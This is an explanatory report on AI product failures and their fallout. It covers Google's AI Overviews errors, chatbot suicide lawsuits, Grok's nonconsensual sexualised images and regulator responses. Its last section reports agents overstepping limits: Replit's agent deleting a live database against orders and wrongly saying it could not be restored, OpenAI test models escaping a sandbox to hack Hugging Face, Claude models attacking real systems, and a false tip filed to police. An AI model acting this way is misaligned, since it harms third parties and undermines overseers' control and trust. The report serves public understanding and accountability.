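Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people at the end of August 2024, six months after pausing it, with a new image model called Imagen 3. The feature was first available only to paying users and only in English. Google said it had improved its technology, evaluation sets and red-teaming, but that not every image would be perfect (9to5Google, 2024). Gemini would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals, children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Those limits reduce the risk of deepfakes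 and abuse, but they would not have stopped Gemini from drawing a Black Viking, so users had to rely on the improved tuning and tests to prevent such errors. Unlike the gorilla label, the feature was restored, so users could check the results for themselves.

### Glue and rocks, May 2024

Between the pause and the return, Google had another failure in its most important product. In May 2024 it brought AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the US. Users quickly found absurd ones. One Overview suggested keeping cheese on a pizza by mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", according to Fortune (2024). Another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* recounts that a reporter confirmed the advice to eat one to three rocks a day and traced it to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Platformer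 also describes Overviews that included gasoline in spaghetti and gave the number of white American presidents as only 17.

These errors had a different origin from Bard's. For an AI Overview, Google's search system retrieves web pages and the model summarises them, so the answer does not depend only on the model's training. Google's account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, explained that almost nobody had seriously asked or written about how many rocks to eat. A geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, and the Overview repeated it because there were few other pages on the subject. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. Retrieval can keep a model from inventing an answer, but the model can still present a joke as fact if it doesn't recognise it as one.

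Google made more than a dozen changes. It tried to detect nonsensical questions and show no Overview for them, limited its use of satire and posts by ordinary users, and tightened the conditions for showing Overviews on health questions. It also said many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. In its post, Google explained the errors but didn't apologise for them.

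As reassurance, Google reported that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an Overview produced content that violated its policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it would not include an error such as a wrong date. On accuracy, the company said only that Overviews matched featured snippets, an older feature, in its own tests.

### How accurate AI Overviews are in 2026

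The startup Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google at the request of *The New York Times*, whose article also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Google's AI Overviews answered 85 percent correctly in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 percent, so users were less able to confirm a correct answer by following the links.

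Google objected that the questions came from an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percent of the same result on Google's own corrected version of the benchmark. Oumi sells technology for checking AI output, so it also has an interest in the result. Its figures on whether sources support the Overviews are less reliable than its accuracy figures, because it compared each Overview only with the passages Google linked, not with the whole page.

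The *Times* article reports Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is roughly 50 million. But this assumes that every search produces an Overview. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received an Overview for only 13.7 percent of them. If that share and Oumi's error rate held for all searches, Google would still give about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

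Xu and colleagues also split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11 percent of the claims were unsupported. Most of these did not appear in any cited page, but 2.7 percent of all claims contradicted one. The researchers could not read linked videos and social media posts, and they calculate that the unsupported share could be as low as 5.3 percent if those sources backed the claims. Health claims were supported most often, at about 95 percent.

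A study of harder health questions had much worse results. In September 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 questions to Google from a benchmark for which physicians had written marking criteria. It estimates that the cited pages supported only 57 percent of the statements they were cited for. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22 percent of the Overviews made at least one such claim. One such claim was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

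The 22 percent figure covers only questions where physicians had anticipated a particular mistake, and the benchmark's questions are longer than typical searches, so it is not the share of all health Overviews that are dangerous. Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency in 95 percent of the emergency questions. They lost most of their accuracy points for missing information, not false statements. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and how well its sources supported it, so the links are a poor guide to which medical answers to believe.

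The errors of 2026 are also harder to notice than the advice to put glue on pizza. One Overview in Oumi's test gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. A Toronto data analyst saw a news story that mentioned the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when he had died. Google displayed an Overview saying there were no credible reports of his death directly above a news article about it. Overviews also still make errors when the web has little information on a topic. A BBC podcaster invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his blog, and a day later Google ranked him first among technology journalists in the sport. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches. As absurd answers become rarer, people may see fewer reasons for distrust while still receiving millions of plausible errors.

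Courts can respond to a false answer even if it gets little publicity. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews, as reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). By October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). On that view, Google cannot avoid responsibility for a summary just by linking to other people's pages.

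### What Alphabet's share price can reveal

Reports of the Bard and Gemini failures often mentioned the falling shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. When the telescope error became news on 8 February 2023, the shares fell 7.7 percent, erasing about $100 billion of market value. They fell more than 4 percent the next day. On 26 February 2024, the Monday after Raghavan's apology, they fell about 4.4 percent.

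| Failure | Date of fall | Fall that day | Back above the earlier closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's telescope error | 8 February 2023 | 7.7 percent | Early April 2023, about two months later |
| Gemini's images | 26 February 2024 | About 4.4 percent | 18 March 2024, three weeks later |

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. It is useful for studying a failure because it changes within minutes and each change has an exact date, whereas a survey might come months later. A sharp fall on the day of bad news suggests that investors thought the news mattered to future profits.

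Even so, the failures may not have been the only cause of the share falls. Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before Google's shares fell over Bard, and Google held its own AI presentation in Paris on the day of the fall. Investors may have worried more about a strong competitor than about Bard's mistake about a telescope. In the Gemini case, the shares fell not on the day Google paused the images but two trading days later, when investors were debating whether Google could compete in AI at all.

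Investors' trades also don't show whether the public trusts a product. A shareholder who trusts Gemini might sell because she expects advertisers to leave, and one who distrusts it might buy because he expects people to keep using Google anyway. The recoveries in Alphabet's share price are equally hard to interpret. The shares passed their earlier level in March 2024 on reports that Apple might put Gemini in its iPhones, which was good news for Alphabet's income but didn't show whether users had forgiven Google for the images.

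Use of the product also recovered, or never fell much. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, reports that more than 950 million people use the Gemini app each month. Surveys later found that trust in Gemini was rising, which neither the number of users nor Alphabet's share price could have shown.

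## Chatbots and image tools that harmed people

Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over the deaths of their children and other relatives. Much of what the public knows about these deaths comes from the lawsuits, in which the families choose what to quote and the companies dispute that their chatbots caused the deaths. At the start of 2026, Grok posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children on X.

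### Character.AI and the Garcia lawsuit

Character.AI makes companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its users talk to fictional characters, many of them designed by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, that its messages to him were romantic and sexual, and that he had withdrawn from his ordinary life. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

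Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. Character.AI replied that the US Constitution's free speech guarantee protects its users' right to receive a chatbot's words, much as it protects books and films. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

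In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms they did not publish. The settlement meant Garcia's case would not go to trial, which left Conway's early ruling as its main legal result.

Character.AI changed its product in stages. When Garcia sued, it announced pop-up messages that would direct users to a suicide prevention line. It later added a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In November 2025, more than a year after the lawsuit, it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. By then the company also faced lawsuits from other families and a federal inquiry, so the changes can't be attributed to Garcia's case alone.

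### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and, his parents alleged, came to confide in it instead of in them. They said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam had, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 messages for self-harm but nobody had intervened. The number of mentions is ambiguous, since a reply that urges someone to call a helpline may also mention suicide. The flagged messages are harder for OpenAI to explain, because they suggest that its software had detected the danger.

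In October the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on suicidal conversations in the year before Adam died. This added an alleged integrity failure to their earlier claim of careless design.

In its November court response, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed, among other things, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been at risk long before he used it. Both of these points bear directly on causation. OpenAI's appeal to its terms is a weaker reason to trust the company, because it knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and had no reliable way to identify them.

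OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the teenager accepts the link. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to those it judged to be under 18. This doesn't require a parent's involvement, but the estimates will be wrong for some users.

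### The cases that followed

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. Four of the suits concerned deaths, three of them of adults. In December the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that his use of ChatGPT had deepened his delusions.

Plaintiffs continued to file cases throughout 2026, and their allegations became more varied:

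- A mother alleged that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, as reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. CBS News also covered a suit by the state of Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
- A man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, according to Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.
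- The parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of practising medicine without a licence.
- In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

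Unlike the other cases, the epilepsy case does not depend on a claim of emotional attachment. The advice the parents describe resembles the bad medical advice in some of Google's AI Overviews, but in this case someone allegedly followed it and died.

### How a long conversation could do harm

The lawsuits over emotional harm tend to describe a similar course of events. A person starts using a chatbot for schoolwork, a game or a passing worry. The chatbot is always available, remembers what the person told it and rarely disagrees. The person starts to tell it things they keep from others, and the conversations grow longer and darker. Eventually, the plaintiffs say, the chatbot gives replies that its safeguards should have blocked.

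OpenAI accepted the last part of this as a general weakness. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, a chatbot might correctly offer a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Microsoft had faced a milder form of the problem with Sydney in 2023.

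Even a safeguard that never weakened would fail more often for the heaviest users. Suppose it handles 99.9 percent of dangerous messages correctly and each failure is independent. Someone who sends 10 such messages has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. The people most dependent on a chatbot are therefore most exposed to its rare failures, and the degradation that OpenAI described would increase their risk further.

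Flattery by chatbots could add to the danger. Several plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, which received a sycophantic update in April 2025, but most of the alleged conversations took place outside the few days when that update was live.

None of this shows that a chatbot caused a particular death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect, and people who sought help because of ChatGPT do not file lawsuits. A family's case has to rest on what the chatbot wrote to the person and on evidence of how the person was doing before the conversations.

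### Meta's rules on romantic chats with minors

Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document for staff on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Under its rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but could not describe sexual acts to a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

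In the other cases, outsiders had to guess at a company's intentions from its chatbot's behaviour, but Meta's staff had written the permission down in the document. According to Reuters, the company's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved it. That made it hard to describe the problem as a technical fault, and the document was enough to cause a scandal without Reuters finding an injured child.

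Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders or romance. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

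On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from engagement, design characters and enforce age limits.

The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to reply, but the study itself can't end in a fine. The FTC usually publishes a report and can use what it learns to open separate cases. Its last big study of this kind, of social media and video companies, began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot findings would appear in mid-2029. The FTC no longer accepted the companies' public assurances as enough, but it still relied on them to provide the answers.

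### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly moments later. Requests soared after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, *The New York Times*). One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a picture of herself.

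Several groups tried to measure how many of the images were sexualised, and their answers vary widely:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65 percent, or about 3 million |
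| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53 percent of 20,000 images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

Conger and colleagues took the total from a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. CCDH, a campaign group that studies online hate, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. An OpenAI model classified them, and people checked every image that seemed to show a child, according to Red Hot Cyber. CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, which partly explains its higher figure.

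CCDH's best-known figure is its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample, or about 0.5 percent, and scaled that share up to the full set. Because the count is small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 as a minimum and as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's category is broader than that legal term because it includes children in swimwear.

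The hourly rates differ even more. Oh's figure, from Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), is more than a hundred times higher than the detection company Copyleaks's estimate. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it looked only at the images it could observe on the day the surge began.

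The weak point in all these totals is consent, which CCDH did not assess, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users surely asked for pictures of themselves or, like Musk, thought it was funny. The best evidence that most did not comes from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which found that 95 percent of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people. Of those making the requests, 83 percent appeared to be male, and 81 percent of the people shown in minimal attire were women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 2 percent of all images in the same sample, sexual or not, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

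### What xAI restricted

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the first admission, a post by Grok saying that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". As in the rogue employee case of May 2025, a post by Grok is poor evidence of what xAI knew or was doing. X's statement put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. When AFP asked xAI about CCDH's findings, it got an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", SpaceDaily reported.

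Crisis researchers treat scapegoating and attacking the accuser as forms of denial. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, argue that such responses can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need. X, however, restricted the tool at the same time as it was blaming its users.

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use the account to undress people in pictures. In mid-January X extended the limits to everyone. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and Grok would refuse to generate such pictures where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

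These measures had an effect on X. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 percent, AI Forensics reported in an update. But when users requested bikinis, Grok mostly produced images of women in leotards instead, Conger and colleagues found. Its separate app and website continued to produce more explicit pictures than X ever had, including full nudity. X had also left 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample accessible as of 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented.

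Other companies had already shown that basic safeguards were possible. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before generating an image, and Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* observes that people had abused both tools far less visibly. The comparison is imperfect because neither tool posts images directly to a social network, where researchers can count them, but it still undercuts any claim that xAI could not have done better. xAI had launched a "spicy" mode for adult content in August 2025, and Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that xAI's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of that year.

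### National blocks and open investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, relying at least partly on the company's promise of more safeguards.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down quickly. In February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would use X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), giving it evidence that X had not selected.

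Ofcom's investigation is still open. In October the regulator said in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it would focus on X's duties over illegal content and make no findings for now on the company's duties to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could bypass X's age checks and view pornography. X had fixed the fault, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is investigating separately.

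The formal case that the European Commission opened on 26 January covers the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to mental health. The Commission is examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions, as the Digital Services Act requires for changes that critically affect a platform's risks. X must keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

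Vergnolle studied X's risk reports and found that none of the three annual reports mentions Grok as a risk. One rates the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, the Commission could establish a breach from X's paperwork without proving anything about any particular image. By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not announced an outcome, though in July it had accepted X's remedies for the unrelated breaches behind the 2025 fine (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

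California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He would have to go to court to enforce the letter. A group of 35 attorneys general then wrote to xAI asking it to do more. *Le Monde* reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

### Why officials acted quickly

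Officials generally acted sooner in these cases than after persona or bias failures, most of which led to no official action. The exception is Grok's praise of Hitler.

| Case | When it became news | Early official step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia lawsuit | October 2024 | Texas investigates Character.AI, December 2024 | About seven weeks |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | A Turkish court blocks posts, 9 July | One day |
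| Meta's rules | 14 August 2025 | A US senator opens an inquiry, 15 August | One day |
| Raine lawsuit | 26 August 2025 | California and Delaware write to OpenAI, 5 September | Ten days |
| Grok's sexualised images | 31 December 2025 | Ofcom contacts X, 5 January | Five days |

The obvious explanation is that children were at the centre of four of these five cases and none of the bias failures. Officials acted over what Meta's rules allowed chatbots to say to children before anyone had shown that a particular child came to harm, which shows how strong the effect can be. But Garcia's son was younger than the Raines' son, and the FTC still did not send its orders until almost 11 months after she sued. By then a second bereaved family had sued a far better-known company, and the Meta scandal was four weeks old. Each case probably made officials quicker to act on the next.

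Grok's images also hurt people who had never chosen to use it. A woman can't opt out of a stranger's request to undress her photo the way a user can stop talking to a chatbot that insults them. This may explain why several governments blocked Grok and none of them blocked ChatGPT over the deaths. Harm to non-users isn't necessary for a quick response, however, because the responses to Adam Raine's death and Meta's rules were also quick, and both cases concerned users.

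The European Commission's responses to two Grok failures come closest to a controlled comparison, because the company, platform and law were the same. The Commission spent six months questioning X after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, but opened a formal investigation less than four weeks after the sexualised images. The victims, the scale and the Commission's patience with X all differed, so two cases can't show which of these caused the faster response.

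Existing law does more to explain where officials acted than how quickly. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture that a user shares on a social network like any other post. Some standalone chatbots fall outside the Act, and on 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Ofcom therefore pursued the milder pictures on X, although the more explicit ones came from Grok's own app and website. If it had acted on severity alone, it would have started with the app. Similarly, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could press OpenAI within days partly because they already had authority over its non-profit parent.

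Garcia and Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee about their sons on 16 September 2025, five days after the FTC had announced its inquiry, so their testimony cannot explain the first official steps. The action against Grok did not depend on testimony from bereaved families either. The families' lawsuits mattered earlier because they made private conversations with companion chatbots public. Millions of people could see Grok's pictures on X, but regulators could read what ChatGPT had written to Adam Raine only because his parents found it on his phone and put it in a public complaint.

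## AI agents that acted outside their instructions

When an AI agent misbehaves in a company's own tests, the evidence is usually in the company's logs, not on a user's phone, where the Raines found their son's conversations. Outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them. OpenAI and Anthropic reported many such failures in 2026, and the European Commission is now preparing to investigate both companies over some of them.

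### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

An earlier case became public through a customer, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. He was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then said he could not restore the data, but he tried and was able to.

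The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Like Grok's story about a rogue employee, this is poor evidence of the cause. An order to stop makes a deletion less likely but can't rule it out, because the model processes the order as more text when it predicts its next action. Only a technical limit on the agent's access could make a deletion impossible, and this agent had access to the live data.

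Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases addressed the cause because it did not rely on the agent following instructions. Lemkin had publicly asked how anyone could use the product for real work, but he welcomed the changes. No regulator appears to have acted over the deletion, which affected one customer who got his data back.

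### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its models had reached more outside organisations and services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). It published a technical report in late August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also entered OpenAI's internal systems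 and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

Axios's headline refers to warning signs, which makes it harder to see the Hugging Face breach as pure bad luck. Two independent research firms published reports on the same day as OpenAI, so the public did not have to rely only on the company's account. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some questions unanswered.

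### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the activity. The earliest incident dated from April, and all three might have stayed unknown for much longer without the review.

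All three incidents happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of data. To measure what a model can do, developers run these exercises without some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic also hadn't set any limits on where Claude could look for the data. In one incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious code that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems.

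Nobody had told Claude to stay off the internet, so strictly speaking it had not disobeyed an order by going online. Anthropic had described the environment inaccurately and then asked it to break in. In Lemkin's case, by contrast, the agent did what its user had told it not to do. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase such limits as instructions, not as descriptions of the environment.

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). On this view, Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It was also reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

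### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote while working. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose code had run on the 15 systems, mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

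The example of the model that stopped its attack also became less reassuring. When researchers restarted the model, it continued the attack in most runs, so Anthropic thought the model's decision to stop might have been luck. The September account also reported that the model that reached the database had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

Anthropic also had to correct its count because its first search had missed some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had written and done, and found no others as serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic was cautious about applying these rates to the real world, partly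 because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

These corrections made Anthropic look worse than its first report had. They are a reason to trust its willingness to revise its claims, but they also show why a regulator should not treat a company's first account as settled. Anthropic had published within a week of finding the incidents and blamed that haste for the limits of its early analysis. It has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

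On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made public a related case from its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute did not have to rely on Anthropic to learn of the behaviour, but it had failed to contain the model. It no longer allows internet access by default.

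### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less severe incidents. Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

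The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description of a killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so Claude broke no explicit rule. A person with the same instructions would probably have understood that they did not permit inventing a witness to a murder.

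The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the department's statement: "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

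The disclosure did not win the police department's goodwill, at least in public. Anthropic presented its report as transparency about minor incidents, but the police saw a company that had taken nearly 12 weeks to tell them about a false statement in a murder case. The false tip caused far less damage than the break-ins in July, but people can understand why it was wrong without technical knowledge.

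### Changes that followed, and changes that did not

Anthropic's clearest response to its October findings was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported the suspension two days after the disclosure. The suspension makes another false tip during an internal evaluation much less likely, however the model is trained, but tests without live websites may reveal less about how an agent behaves on them.

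After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training, and built a monitor that can block an agent's action before it happens. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists these changes alongside a much larger effort that moved roughly 150 of Anthropic's product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That effort began in April, before Anthropic knew of the incidents, so they cannot have caused it. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

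On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement followed four months of embarrassing disclosures, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He had some reason to play down a connection, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic was responding to its agents' failures.

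### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that build the most capable models to evaluate and limit the dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents about the summer's break-ins. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests marked a loss of regulatory trust, as the office moved from accepting the companies' assurances to questioning them.

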